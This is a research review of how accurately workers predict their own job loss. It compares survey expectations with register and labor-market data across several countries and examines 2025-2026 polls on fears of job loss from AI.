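Hartmann and Leth-Petersen (2023), in *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance*, matched telephone interviews with 11,511 Danes between 2010 and 2016 to tax and benefit registers. At the start of each year, interviewers asked respondents for the percent chance that they would be without a job at some point that year. The average answer was 17%, but only 6% of respondents became unemployed, defined as spending time on unemployment insurance payments with no income from an employer. Unemployment insurance is voluntary in Denmark, and about a fifth of respondents did not belong to a fund, so the count may miss some people who were out of work. If nonmembers were unemployed as often as members, the true rate would still be below 8%.

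The predictive slope was 0.33, or 0.23 after controlling for sex, age, education, income and unemployment in the previous year. Without the controls, actual risk was about 1% for people who answered 0, 17% for those who answered 50 and 33% for those who answered 100. People who had been unemployed the year before were right to be more fearful, but they overestimated their risk by about 11 percentage points, as did everyone else. They put their risk at 50%, and 39% became unemployed. The others put it at 14%, and 4% became unemployed.

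Registers also include people who declined the survey, so researchers can compare them with respondents. In 2016, respondents were unemployed for an average of 5.7 days and non-respondents for 7.0 days. Respondents were also better educated and more likely to have unemployment insurance. The survey therefore somewhat under-represented insecure workers, but not enough to explain the 11-point gap between stated and actual risk.

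Dutch and Danish workers seem to act on their answers, which suggests that the answers are more than guesses made to satisfy an interviewer. In the Netherlands, a household whose main earner reported a 50% chance of losing their job added about €400 more to its savings that year than a similar household whose main earner reported no chance. The difference is large, since the average household added €418. When a Dane's stated risk rose by ten percentage points, the chance that he or she belonged to an unemployment insurance fund rose by 0.3 percentage points. This effect is small, but few Danes join or leave a fund in any year.

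In January 2021 a different Danish survey asked 10,942 employed people to divide 100 points among staying with their employer, being laid off, quitting and leaving for some other reason. *Subjective Earnings Risk* (Caplin, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) reports average answers of 83% for staying, 11% for quitting and 6% for a layoff. The stated layoff risk is about a third of the average in the earlier survey. The format may be part of the reason, since people dividing 100 points among four outcomes cannot give 50 to each, but nobody has put both questions to the same people. The gap may also arise because the earlier question covered any period without a job and its respondents included people who were already unemployed, or because Danish employment grew strongly in 2021.

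Danish registers do not distinguish layoffs from quits, so Caplin and colleagues could check only workers' estimates of their chance of staying. At every age, the average estimate was close to the share of workers who stayed, and both were lower among the young. Errors that cancel out could also produce this match. For example, workers might overstate their risk of a layoff by three points and understate their chance of quitting by the same amount. Comparing averages by age also does not show whether the workers who expected to leave were the ones who left.

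The evidence on earnings comes closer to testing individuals. Caplin and colleagues combined each person's answers about staying, leaving, time out of work and pay into an expected change in earnings for 2021. They then sorted people into 20 groups by this expectation and compared each group's expected change with tax records. The slope was 1.03, so a group that expected growth ten points higher than another group's saw growth about ten points higher. Random errors would normally pull such a slope well below 1, but they may partly cancel here because each expectation draws on many answers.

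Much of this knowledge is missing from the registers. In a 2025 version of the paper, Caplin and colleagues try to predict people's expected earnings growth from age, earnings, sex, education, past earnings growth, recent unemployment and public or private sector employment. Together these explain less than 3% of the differences between people. Since the expectations are right on average, most of the rest can hardly be noise. But some of it must reflect workers' own plans. Someone who intends to retire or go part-time can forecast a fall in earnings without knowing anything about the employer's plans.

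### What workers learn from people they know

Campbell and colleagues did not test whether British workers with unemployed friends were right to be more afraid. Hartmann (2025), in *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and Precautionary Behavior*, ran a similar test on the Danes interviewed between 2010 and 2016. She used registers to identify each respondent's relatives, coworkers and former classmates, and then those people's own relatives, coworkers and classmates. The respondent has no recorded tie to these indirect contacts, such as a sibling's classmate or a coworker's partner. Hartmann excluded indirect contacts who lived in the respondent's municipality, to keep local economic conditions from affecting the results.

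When the share of indirect contacts who had been unemployed was one percentage point higher, the respondent's risk of unemployment in the following year was 0.27 points higher, and the risk the respondent stated was 0.19 points higher. These estimates control for the respondent's history of unemployment and for yearly changes in each municipality, industry, occupation and level of education. Unemployment among indirect contacts therefore helps predict a worker's own unemployment, and workers' expectations reflect this risk.

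Hartmann interprets this as news passing from person to person. The link is strongest when a coworker connects the respondent to the contact, and among workers who are younger or new to their job, who have less experience of their own to rely on. But registers don't record conversations, and a coworker's former colleagues probably do similar work for similar firms, so the same fall in demand could both eliminate their jobs and be visible at the respondent's workplace. In either case, workers learn from the people and work around them. They are unlikely to have learned it from general news about the economy, because the analysis controls for industry and occupation.

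### What workers do not know about their employers

Some employers lay off a far larger share of their workers than others, year after year. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, measured this with Austrian social insurance records for firms with more than ten employees. They counted a layoff whenever a worker left a job and then spent at least seven days unemployed. A firm with a layoff rate one percentage point higher than another's in one year had a rate 0.64 points higher in the next, or 0.84 points higher if both had over 100 employees. On average, a firm that laid off nobody last year would lay off about 3% of its workers this year, and one that laid off 20% would lay off about 16%. Firm growth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in layoff rates, so shrinking firms do not explain the pattern.

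Lehner and colleagues tested whether some firms have higher layoff rates only because they hire people who are more likely to lose any job. They followed workers who had been with one employer for at least three years and then moved directly to another. For each percentage point by which the new firm's past layoff rate exceeded the old firm's, the worker's own risk of layoff rose by 0.18 percentage points. They estimate that firms and the workers they hire each account for about half of the differences in layoff rates. Knowing an employer's layoff record would therefore help workers judge their own risk.

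Workers know little about their employer's layoff record. In November 2024, Lehner and colleagues asked unemployed people in Lower Austria what share of staff their last employer had laid off in 2023. Respondents were told that the average was 11%, yet 75% overestimated their employer's share and only 26% came within five percentage points of it. When asked whether the firm's rate was above or below the median for firms of its size, 52% were right, about the same as chance. Those who had worked for two firms did no better at picking the one with more layoffs. Even so, 65% said they were very or somewhat confident in their estimate.

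When a firm's actual layoff rate was one percentage point higher, people's estimates of it were only 0.14 points higher. On average, people from a firm that had laid off nobody put its rate at 18%, and people from a firm that had laid off half its staff put it at 25%. Random errors around a correct belief would lower the slope if estimates were used to predict actual rates, but they would not lower this slope, which predicts estimates from actual rates. Careless answers would lower it, but the slope rose only to 0.18 among people who could earn an extra raffle ticket for accuracy, and to 0.19 among those who passed a test on percentages.

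The sample may make workers look less informed than they are. All respondents were out of work, and someone who has just lost a job at a safe firm may conclude that the firm is risky. Fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey. The question was also about the whole firm, and a warehouse worker may know how many people left the warehouse but nothing about the head office. The result is still relevant, because most people know more about their last employer than about one they have never worked for.

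Workers care about firms' layoff rates even though they know little about them. In hypothetical choices, the median respondent would give up 2.2% of pay to work for a firm that had laid off one percentage point fewer of its staff. Lehner and colleagues also told some respondents the true layoff rate for a type of firm, such as large firms or those in a certain industry. People who learned that the rate was ten points higher than they had thought raised their estimate of their own risk at such a firm by 4.3 points and planned to apply to fewer of these firms.

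The Austrian results are consistent with the evidence that workers can partly foresee their own job loss. A worker may know that a contract will not be renewed, or that two colleagues have lost their jobs, without knowing what share of the firm's staff left that year or how that compares with other firms. If an employer plans to automate work in a department where a worker knows nobody, that worker may know no more about it than an outsider until the first people leave.

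## Average job fears in recessions and after a structural shock

Workers who fear losing their jobs lose them more often than others, but that doesn't mean job losses rise after average fear rises. A recession raises the risk for millions of people at once, and few of them can foresee it from their own workplace. But averaging a thousand answers cancels out some of the individual errors, so the average could be a good guide to the economy even though individual workers predict their own job losses poorly.

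### Perceived, forecast and actual risk in the United States

*Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk workers perceived with both the job losses that followed and the best forecast possible at the time, to avoid blaming workers for not predicting shocks that nobody could foresee.

Du and colleagues took their data on perceived risk from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run every month since 2013 with about 1,300 household heads. Employed respondents give the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. To reconstruct the answers back to 1978, Du and colleagues used an older University of Michigan survey that covers personal finances, plans for large purchases and news people have heard about the economy. They used the years in which both surveys ran to work out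 which Michigan answers, together with official figures such as the unemployment rate, best predicted perceived job risk. They then used those predictors to estimate perceived risk in the earlier years.

The method only works if the answers were related in the same way in 1980 as in 2015. As a check, Du and colleagues used it to reconstruct two series that Michigan had collected for much longer, including the chance of losing one's job within five years. The reconstructions correlated with the real answers at 0.80 to 0.99.

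To estimate the objective risk, Du and colleagues built a model to forecast the share of employed people who would become unemployed over the next three months. The model selected its predictors from about 600 economic series, using only figures available at the time. Its forecasts missed the start of the pandemic but were otherwise accurate, though only slightly better than a simple projection from the latest rate. They took the actual rate from the government's monthly household survey and converted all three measures to a three-month risk.

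| Recession began | Perceived risk, start to end | Forecast risk, start to end | Actual rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 3.6% to 4.0% | 3.7% to 4.7% | 4.4% to 4.7% |
| March 2001 | 4.2% to 4.4% | 3.2% to 3.9% | 3.4% to 4.2% |
| December 2007 | 4.2% to 4.7% | 3.3% to 5.4% | 3.4% to 5.1% |
| February 2020 | 3.6% to 4.3% | 3.1% to 5.5% | 2.6% to 16.0% |

Perceived risk rose by 5 to 19% in every recession, while forecast risk rose by 22 to 77%. Over the whole period, when forecast risk was 10% higher, average perceived risk was only about 2% higher. Du and colleagues find an even weaker response when they use only the real answers collected since 2013, so the weak response is probably not just a result of the statistical reconstruction, which tends to be smoother than real answers.

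Average perceived risk is a weak guide to job losses in the economy. Its correlation with the actual rate of job loss three months later is 0.51 since 2013 and 0.16 over the longer, partly reconstructed period. Workers are better at predicting how easy it will be to find work. When they estimate their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing their present one, the correlation between their answers and the rate at which unemployed people later found work is 0.61 since 2013 and 0.81 over the longer period. A forecaster may learn more about the labor market by asking workers whether they could replace their job than whether they will lose it. But even the higher correlations don't prove that the answers add anything to the current unemployment rate, which also helps to predict both job loss and job finding.

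Du and colleagues offer two reasons for the slow response. Workers may be slow to notice that the economy has changed, or they may notice and correctly conclude that their own job is as safe as before, because a recession raises the risk much more for some people than for others. Differences between workers' answers give some support to the second explanation. When forecast risk was 10% higher, the median answer was nearly 7% higher, while the 75th-percentile answer was less than 3% higher. People who always give high answers have a large effect on the average, and their answers change little. Because many answers of 50 and 100 seem to be mistakes, a forecaster would probably do better to follow the median.

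Differences by education suggest that some workers are slow to notice when their risk of job loss rises. Americans with no more than a high school education have the highest risk, and it rises most in recessions. Yet their perceived risk rose by under 2% for each 10% rise in the risk forecast for their group, compared with over 3% for people with more schooling.

### Fear during the pandemic

Mueller and Spinnewijn's flat figure for 2020 seems to come from yearly averages, while the monthly answers changed sharply. Koşar and van der Klaauw (2023), in *Workers' Perceptions of Earnings Growth and Employment Risk*, use the same New York Fed survey and find that the average stated risk of job loss was stable at around 13.5% before the pandemic and jumped to 21% when it began. The average then fell steadily to 10.4% in April 2022, well below its pre-pandemic level, and was 11.8% that December.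 Respondents stay in the survey for up to a year, so most of the monthly change comes from people changing their answers.

The rise from 13.5% to 21% is also much larger than the one in the table above. The table's figure for the end of the 2020 recession is equivalent to about 16% over a year, so Du and colleagues' series may smooth out part of any sudden jump. Workers can evidently react within weeks when a shock is as obvious as a pandemic. But their fear rose only when the crisis arrived, so it gave no warning. It also rose by just over half, while the actual rate of job loss rose sixfold.

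### Overshooting in Australia

Australian workers, by contrast, seem to have overstated their risk of job loss by more than usual during the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis. In *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, Penrose and La Cava compare each worker's stated risk with a statistical estimate of their true risk. Stated risk rose by more than the estimates in both periods. The gap was also wider from about 2013 than before the crisis.

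Workers can adjust slowly and still overshoot, partly because of how researchers measure the two. Suppose workers put their risk of job loss at 10% when it is 5%. A downturn then raises the actual risk by a fifth, to 6%, and workers raise their answers by 15%, to 11.5%. They have reacted too little in proportion, which is what Du and colleagues measure. But they now overstate the risk by 5.5 percentage points instead of 5, and Penrose and La Cava measure that gap.

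This arithmetic can't explain the whole difference. When stated risk is twice the real risk, as in Australia, the gap widens only if answers rise at least half as fast as the risk does, and in the United States they rose about a fifth as fast. Timing may explain some of the rest. If workers are equally slow to notice that a downturn has begun and that it has ended, they will underestimate the risk at first and overestimate it later, and an annual survey will often interview them in the later phase. The Australian method may also exaggerate the overshooting, because it estimates real risk from characteristics such as age, industry and time in the job. A bad year raises the risk even for workers whose characteristics haven't changed, so the estimate will rise too little unless it allows for this.

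### Consumers' expectations as a recession signal

Some economists have tried to predict recessions from what people expect to happen to the whole economy rather than to their own jobs. David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson call this "the economics of walking about". They argue that ordinary people pick up signs of trouble from their own experience and people they know before those signs reach official statistics. Their paper *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment* reports that fear of rising unemployment in Europe predicted unemployment 12 months later.

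In *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns*, Blanchflower and Bryson (2021) looked at two indices of US consumer expectations, one from the University of Michigan and one from the Conference Board, a business research group. The Conference Board's index combines expectations about business conditions, jobs and family income over the next six months. Blanchflower and Bryson proposed that a fall of ten points or more in either index signals a recession. By September 2021 the Conference Board's index had fallen 25 points from its March peak. In October they concluded that the country had probably entered a recession around June, or was entering one that autumn.

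Unemployment was falling at the time, from 5.9% in June to 5.2% in August. Blanchflower and Bryson thought that government support during the pandemic had made the usual statistics misleading, and acknowledged that their warning was "a bold call". They repeated it in the 2022 journal version, *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment in the USA*, where their equation predicted that unemployment would rise from 3.8% in February 2022 to 5.8% in February 2023. The official rate that month was 3.6%. Du and colleagues, whose data run to 2024, list no American recession after the one that began in February 2020.

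The failure was easier to foresee than Blanchflower and Bryson's summary of past recessions suggests. The journal version also uses a Michigan question about whether there will be more unemployment in the next 12 months. They report that the share answering "more" rose by over ten points in all six recessions since 1978. But they measure each rise to its peak, which always came after the recession had begun. The table separates the rise before each recession began from the rise after.

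| Recession began | Lowest share beforehand | Share in first month | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 34% | 54% | 72% (May 1980) |
| July 1981 | 24% | 36% | 59% (December 1981) |
| July 1990 | 26% | 37% | 62% (October 1990) |
| March 2001 | 23% | 50% | 60% (September 2001) |
| December 2007 | 27% | 47% | 69% (November 2008) |
| February 2020 | 21% | 23% | 37% (November 2020) |

In five of the six recessions, the share had risen by 11 to 27 points by the month the recession began. In 2020 it had risen by 2 points. Between July and November 2021 it rose by 12 points, from 14% to 26%, but no recession followed. This rise matched the one before the 1981 recession and was slightly larger than the one before the 1990 recession. A forecaster using only this question could not have distinguished it from a rise that preceded a recession.

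Blanchflower and Bryson also show that their equation would have predicted unemployment well in the past. With the figures for February 2001, it gives an unemployment rate of 5.4% a year later, and the actual rate was 5.7%. With those for November 2007, it gives 6.2%, and the actual rate was 6.8%. However, they had fitted the equation to data that included both recessions. The forecast for February 2023, which tested the equation on new data, was too high by more than two points.

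These expectations still help predict unemployment. In Blanchflower and Bryson's data, when the share of people expecting more unemployment was ten percentage points higher, the unemployment rate a year later was about 0.4 points higher, after controlling for the current rate and Michigan's index. In the euro area, fear of unemployment began to rise sharply in June 2007, a year before unemployment did. Du and colleagues' forecasting model also often used answers to the Michigan survey, including whether people had recently heard good or bad news about jobs. So the news people hear can help predict job losses across the economy, even if it doesn't help them predict whether they will lose their own job.

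### East Germany after reunification

Unlike American and Australian workers, who had lived through recessions, East Germans in 1990 had almost no experience of unemployment, because the communist state had guaranteed them work. Within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall, the East had adopted West Germany's currency and institutions and begun to privatise its state-owned firms, many of which cut staff or closed. This makes East Germany the closest precedent for a threat to jobs that workers had not seen before.

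Emmler and Fitzenberger (2021), in *Temporary Overpessimism*, use the German Socio-Economic Panel to compare what East and West Germans expected with what happened to them. They count workers as expecting job loss if they said they would "likely" or "surely" lose their job within two years. From 1999, when the survey switched to percentages, they count answers of 60% or more. They count workers as having lost their job if they were unemployed for at least a month in those two years or took early retirement, which many older East Germans did to avoid unemployment.

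In 1991 nearly half of East German workers expected to lose their jobs, and about 31% did. In West Germany, 4% expected to and 7% did. East German workers were right that they faced a far higher risk, but the share who expected job loss was more than 1.5 times the share who experienced it.

East German workers were also fairly good at judging whether their own jobs were at risk. Emmler and Fitzenberger's figures imply that about 45% of those who expected to lose their jobs did so, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Even so, about 27% of all East German workers expected to lose their jobs but did not.

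These figures probably make the error look larger than it was. A worker who puts the risk at 55% can reasonably answer "likely" and still keep the job. If "likely" means a better than even chance, at least half of the people who answered "likely" or "surely" should have lost their jobs. About 45% did, so by that standard they were only slightly too pessimistic. But Emmler and Fitzenberger also estimate each worker's risk from recorded characteristics, and many workers who expected to lose their jobs had an estimated risk of only 10 to 20%. Few of them can have had good reason to think job loss likely.

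The error shrank quickly at first and then more slowly. By about 1996 the share of East Germans who expected to lose their jobs matched the share who did, and by 1999 expectations were close to West German levels. Emmler and Fitzenberger also report how many of the workers who kept their jobs, and how many of those who were laid off, had expected to lose them.

| Expected to lose their job | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1999 |
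|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who then kept it | 40% | 22% | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Workers laid off within two years | 74% | 60% | 41% | 29% | 30% |

False alarms among East German workers nearly halved within a year. But as workers became less worried, they also foresaw a smaller share of the layoffs that did happen. In 1991 three-quarters of those laid off had expected it, but by 1996 fewer than a third had, partly because layoffs became harder to predict once the mass closures were over. Overall accuracy still improved. The share of East Germans who correctly predicted whether they would keep their jobs rose from 63% in 1991 to 83% by the end of the decade, compared with about 90% in the West.

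Emmler and Fitzenberger trace much of the early pessimism to how workers interpreted news about their employer. In 1991, 64% of workers expected their firm to cut staff in the following year. Holding other characteristics constant, these workers were 41 percentage points more likely to expect to lose their job than workers who expected their firm to grow, but only 13 points more likely to lose it. By 1999 these gaps were 20 and 6 points. Workers had learned that they could keep their job while their firm shrank, although they still gave news about their firm too much weight.

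A weakness of the comparison is that the survey asked only whether the workforce would shrink, not by how much. The cuts in 1991 were probably much deeper than those in 1999, so some of the apparent learning may be a correct response to better news. Emmler and Fitzenberger estimate that the recovery alone would have produced about 55% of the fall in job fears by 1999 if workers had kept interpreting events as they did in 1991, and at most 26% if they had interpreted events all along as they did in 1999.

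Workers also misjudged the risk in their industries. In 1991, those in manufacturing, farming, energy and mining were 11 points more likely to expect job loss than similar workers in trade and transport, but their actual risk was about the same. Workers gave too little weight to their own recent unemployment, which raised their risk of losing a job by 32 points but their expectation of losing it by only 15.

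East German workers' fears adjusted quickly. In 1990, the year of reunification, almost half already expected to lose their jobs. The change in the economy was obvious, whereas a recession can be months old before economists agree that it has begun. AI is spreading less evenly than the market economy did in East Germany, and its effects on a given employer are harder to see, so workers' errors about AI may differ in size and duration from the East German error, which lasted five years. The cause of the error is more likely to be the same, because a worker who hears that AI will shrink a firm or an industry can easily mistake this for a forecast about their own job.

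### Educated workers' fears in 2026

The New York Fed survey also asks people how likely it is that the national unemployment rate will be higher in a year. Quartz's *White-collar workers are anxious about job security* reports that the average answer was 41.8% in December 2025, nearly two percentage points above its average for the year, and passed 43% in spring 2026. The highest figure during the pandemic was 50.9%. In most earlier years, people with lower incomes and less education were the most pessimistic, but the 2026 rise was sharpest among the most educated and highest-paid.

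These people were forecasting national conditions, and such forecasts are only weakly related to fear for one's own job. Koşar and van der Klaauw find that when someone raises their estimate of the chance of higher national unemployment by ten percentage points, they raise their stated risk of losing their own job by only about half a point. Across different people, a ten-point difference in the national forecast goes with a 1.6-point difference in stated personal risk. Even using the larger figure, a three-point rise in the national series would correspond to a rise of about half a point in workers' fears for their own jobs.

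In the survey's May 2026 release, workers also gave an average chance of 20.8% of leaving their job voluntarily, the highest in years. That doesn't look like the start of a panic, since expected quits fell sharply when the pandemic began and fear of layoffs rose. But the average chance they gave of finding a new job after losing their present one was 43.7%, the lowest in months. This may be the more worrying sign, because workers' average answers to this question have been the better guide to what followed.

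Quartz argues that white-collar anxiety is running ahead of layoffs, but it gives no layoff figures. It cites a 2025 New York Fed finding that college graduates were nearly 12 percentage points more likely to be employed than people without a degree. That shows graduates were still better off than others, but not whether more of them were losing their jobs. In early 2026, recent graduates had an unemployment rate of about 5.7%, and 41.5% of those employed had jobs that did not require a degree. Employers can cause both problems by hiring less, without laying anyone off. In that case, educated people could be right both to expect higher unemployment and to think their own jobs are safe.

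High earners were also more pessimistic than low earners during the financial crisis. In late 2008, 74% of Americans in the top third by income expected unemployment to rise, compared with 59% in the bottom third. Unemployment did rise, but the risk of job loss increases more for less-educated workers in recessions. By late 2009, high earners' pessimism had faded fastest.

Quartz attributes the 2026 rise partly to automation of white-collar tasks, along with slower hiring after the pandemic and weaker pay growth. The New York Fed's question does not cover people's reasons for expecting unemployment to rise, so the answers cannot show how much of the fear comes from AI.

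## What workers say when asked about automation and AI

Unlike the New York Fed, other pollsters name AI or technology as the cause when they ask about job loss. In American surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who fear or expect job losses from AI ranges from about 10% to 71%. Most of this spread comes from differences in whose job the question is about, how soon the loss would happen, and whether people are asked for a worry, a prediction or a percentage.

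### Whose job, and how soon

Gallup regularly asks employed adults in August whether they worry about their job becoming "obsolete because of technology", and specifies that it means worries about what might happen to them "personally, in the near future". *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% were worried in August 2026, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup (2023) reports earlier figures of 13% in 2017, when the wording was slightly different, 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023. The 2023 poll had only 491 respondents and a margin of error of five points. With samples of that size, a seven-point rise in one year is barely more than chance could produce, but a doubling since 2017 is far more. The question doesn't mention AI, so the percentages include both cashiers worried about self-checkout machines and translators worried about chatbots.

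Gallup also asks a much larger panel how likely it is that their job will disappear within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 18% of 23,717 employees called this very or somewhat likely in February 2026, up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* finds that only 3 to 4% chose "very likely" in most waves since 2023. In an older Gallup poll, the share of workers who thought technology would probably eliminate their job was 13% for the next five years and 26% for the next 20.

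Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked about households instead. In June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that they or someone they live with could lose a job to AI, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. A question about households gives a higher figure than one about individuals, even if nobody is more afraid. If 27% of workers fear for their own job, as in Gallup's poll, and partners' fears are unrelated, then 47% of two-earner couples include at least one worried person.

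In August 2025, 71% of the 4,446 adults polled by Reuters and Ipsos feared that AI would "put people out of work permanently", according to *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong, 2025). The Reuters/Ipsos figure from ten months later is 18 points lower, but the two can't be read as a trend, because the earlier question covered anybody's job and the later one covered only the jobs of people in the respondent's household.

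Pew Research Center asks U.S. adults how AI will affect the number of jobs in the country as a whole over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Many of these adults are retired or still studying. Their prediction could also come true without layoffs, if employers stop replacing people who leave.

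Three other surveys asked workers more specific questions. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, asked for the percent chance that their employer would eliminate their job. For *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked workers about their worry and about their industry.

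| Source | Event in the question | Period | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | Losing own job to AI | None given | Employed household heads | Just over 10% worried |
| Kemp, for Gallup, February 2026 | Technology or AI eliminating own job | 5 years | 23,717 employees | 18% very or somewhat likely |
| Saad, for Gallup, August 2026 | Technology making own job obsolete | "Near future" | Employed adults | 27% worried |
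| Hartley and colleagues, March 2026 | Losing own job to generative AI | 2 years | Workers who had heard of it | Average chance 20% |
| SHRM, 2025 | Employer eliminating own job because of generative AI | 5 years | 9,146 workers in 46 occupations | Most say 10% or less |
| Europe Sun, from Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | AI costing someone in the household a job | None given | Adults | 53% worried |
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in own industry | None given | Employed household heads | 60% expect it |
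| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | AI leading to fewer US jobs | 20 years | 3,488 adults | 71% expect it |

More respondents express fear of job loss when the question is further removed from their own job. Fear has risen on every question that pollsters have repeated, so the trend is better established than any single estimate of how many people are afraid.

### An average of 20% and a typical answer of 5%

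Hartley and colleagues designed their survey mainly to measure how many people use generative AI at work. They surveyed 25,146 Americans online in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, recruited through Dynata, a company that supplies survey respondents. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers weighted the answers to match the working population by age, sex, education and race.

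After reading a short definition of generative AI, respondents gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

The averages for all workers and for non-users come from a single quarter, so they cannot show a trend. Hartley and colleagues left the question out in December 2024 and asked only users in the next four waves. In March 2026 they asked everyone who had heard of generative AI and ended the interview for anyone who had not. The two averages may therefore be slightly too high, since people who have never heard of a technology are unlikely to expect it to take their job.

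Hartley and colleagues compare whole occupations and find no clear sign so far of the job losses that workers fear. They did not survey the same people again, so nobody can check whether those who answered 50 lost their jobs more often than those who answered 0.

The average also hides how few people think they are in serious danger. Among non-users, 53% put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of users. About half of all workers therefore answered below 5%, so the median is close to 5%. For the overall average to reach 20%, the other half must have averaged nearly 40%. Manski and Straub found that workers' expectations of job loss from any cause were similarly skewed in the 1990s.

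Only 10% of users put their risk above 50%. Given the overall average of 25%, the half of users who answered between 5% and 50% must have averaged about 30%. An average that high suggests that many of them answered exactly 50%, which in other surveys often means "I don't know". If so, part of the 20% reflects uncertainty about AI rather than a belief that it will take the person's job.

Workers appeared far less worried in SHRM's survey, although it asked about the next five years instead of two. On a slider from 0 to 100%, 39% of workers put the chance that their employer would eliminate their job because of generative AI at zero, and a clear majority of all workers put it at 10% or less. SHRM also told people to count their job as eliminated even if they had left it by then. The longer period and broader definition should both have raised the estimates.

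The two surveys' results may differ less than their headlines suggest. SHRM emphasises that most workers see little risk, while Hartley and colleagues emphasise the average. Both can be true of the same answers if a minority of workers give very high ones. The samples also differ. SHRM analysed only the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents, and warns that these are not representative of all occupations.

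Gallup's finding that 18% of workers call job loss at least "somewhat likely" within five years is also consistent with half of workers seeing almost no risk, and perhaps one in ten thinking job loss more likely than not, over a shorter period. To estimate how many workers expect to lose their job to AI, forecasters should use the share who give high probabilities. Using the 20% average instead would overstate the number about twofold.

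### Fear of AI compared with fear of any job loss

The risk of losing a job to AI can't be higher than the risk of losing it for any reason over the same period. To see whether 20% is a plausible risk of losing a job to AI, Hartley and colleagues compare it with workers' stated risk of job loss from all causes and with actual job loss, but the figures in their July 2026 draft don't agree. The introduction gives a stated one-year risk from all causes of 16 to 18%. A later passage gives 13%, from the New York Fed's 2024 survey, and an actual one-year rate of 16%, from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a large government panel. In the conclusion, they write that 20% "slightly exceeds" that panel's two-year rate of job loss.

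The table converts each one-year figure to a two-year figure for comparison with a two-year question, on the simple assumption that everybody faces the same risk in both years. It also includes Hendren's strict count of involuntary job loss among older Americans.

| Job loss from any cause | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk, in the draft's introduction | 16–18% | about 29–33% |
| Stated risk, New York Fed, 2024 | 13% | about 24% |
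| Actual rate, government panel, in the main text | 16% | about 29% |
| Actual rate, government panel, in the conclusion | not given | just under 20% |
| Actual involuntary loss, Hendren | 3.1% | about 6% |

The converted figures are probably too high, because the same insecure workers tend to be at risk in both years. Even so, the two figures from the government panel are hard to reconcile. If 16% of workers lose a job within one year and fewer than 20% do within two, fewer than 4% lose one for the first time in the second year. That is possible only if job loss is extremely concentrated among the same workers, or if the two figures count different events. Until Hartley and colleagues explain the difference, the safest reading is that workers put their risk from AI alone at roughly the level of all job loss, broadly defined, and about three times the level of involuntary job loss.

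More recently, the Federal Reserve's household survey found that 7% of all adults had lost a job to layoffs in the previous 12 months, up from 6% in 2024, as Mahoning Matters reports. The rate among workers must be higher, since many adults have no job to lose.

The 20% figure is possible, but combined with the New York Fed's figure, it would mean that workers attribute about 20 of the 24 points of their two-year risk of job loss to AI. That would leave four points for closures, lost customers, expired contracts and all the other causes that used to account for nearly all job loss. However, the New York Fed figure is from 2024 and the AI figure is from 2026, and different people answered. Fears of all kinds may have grown in between.

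A likelier explanation is that people give a higher answer when a question names a cause. Someone asked about job loss in general may think of the employer's finances and forget about AI, while someone who has just read a definition of generative AI will have it in mind. Gallup's August poll gives a better test because the same workers answer both questions. In 2017, 13% worried that technology would make their job obsolete and 19% worried about being laid off. By 2023, 22% worried about technology and 20% about a layoff. In 2026, the figures were 27% for technology and 24% for a layoff, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report on the poll by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

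These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an employer may find other work for someone whose job has become obsolete. The differences within each year are too small to mean much, but the change over time is more informative. Between 2017 and 2026, worry about technology rose by 14 points, while worry about a layoff for any reason rose by only five. Many workers who started worrying about technology were either already worried about a layoff or still aren't.

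Questions about household finances show the same pattern. In December 2024, 21% of respondents in the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025) expected AI to make them financially worse off within one to five years. In the University of Michigan's survey that month, 22% expected to be worse off in five years for any reason. Anat Bracha and Jenny Tang, who ran the Boston survey, consider this consistent with AI being a major source of long-term pessimism. The similar percentages could also arise if naming AI prompted people to agree. The two questions also measure different things, since the Michigan question covers all influences on a person's finances. Someone who expects AI to reduce their income but a promotion to raise it by more can give a pessimistic answer in the Boston survey and an optimistic one in the Michigan survey.

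Researchers could avoid the problem by asking about AI and all other causes in the same question. Caplin and colleagues asked Danes to divide 100 points among possible outcomes. If a similar survey split the layoff category into AI and all other causes, respondents could not rate a layoff caused by AI as more likely than a layoff of any kind.

### A doubling in one year

The Boston Fed's surveys give the clearest recent trend in workers' fear of losing their own jobs to AI, because the question stayed the same. Bracha and Tang added it to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations in December 2024 and repeated it a year later with Rees Hagler. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to ..." on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those who answered 4 or 5 as worried. The share of workers who were worried rose from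 5% to just over 10%.

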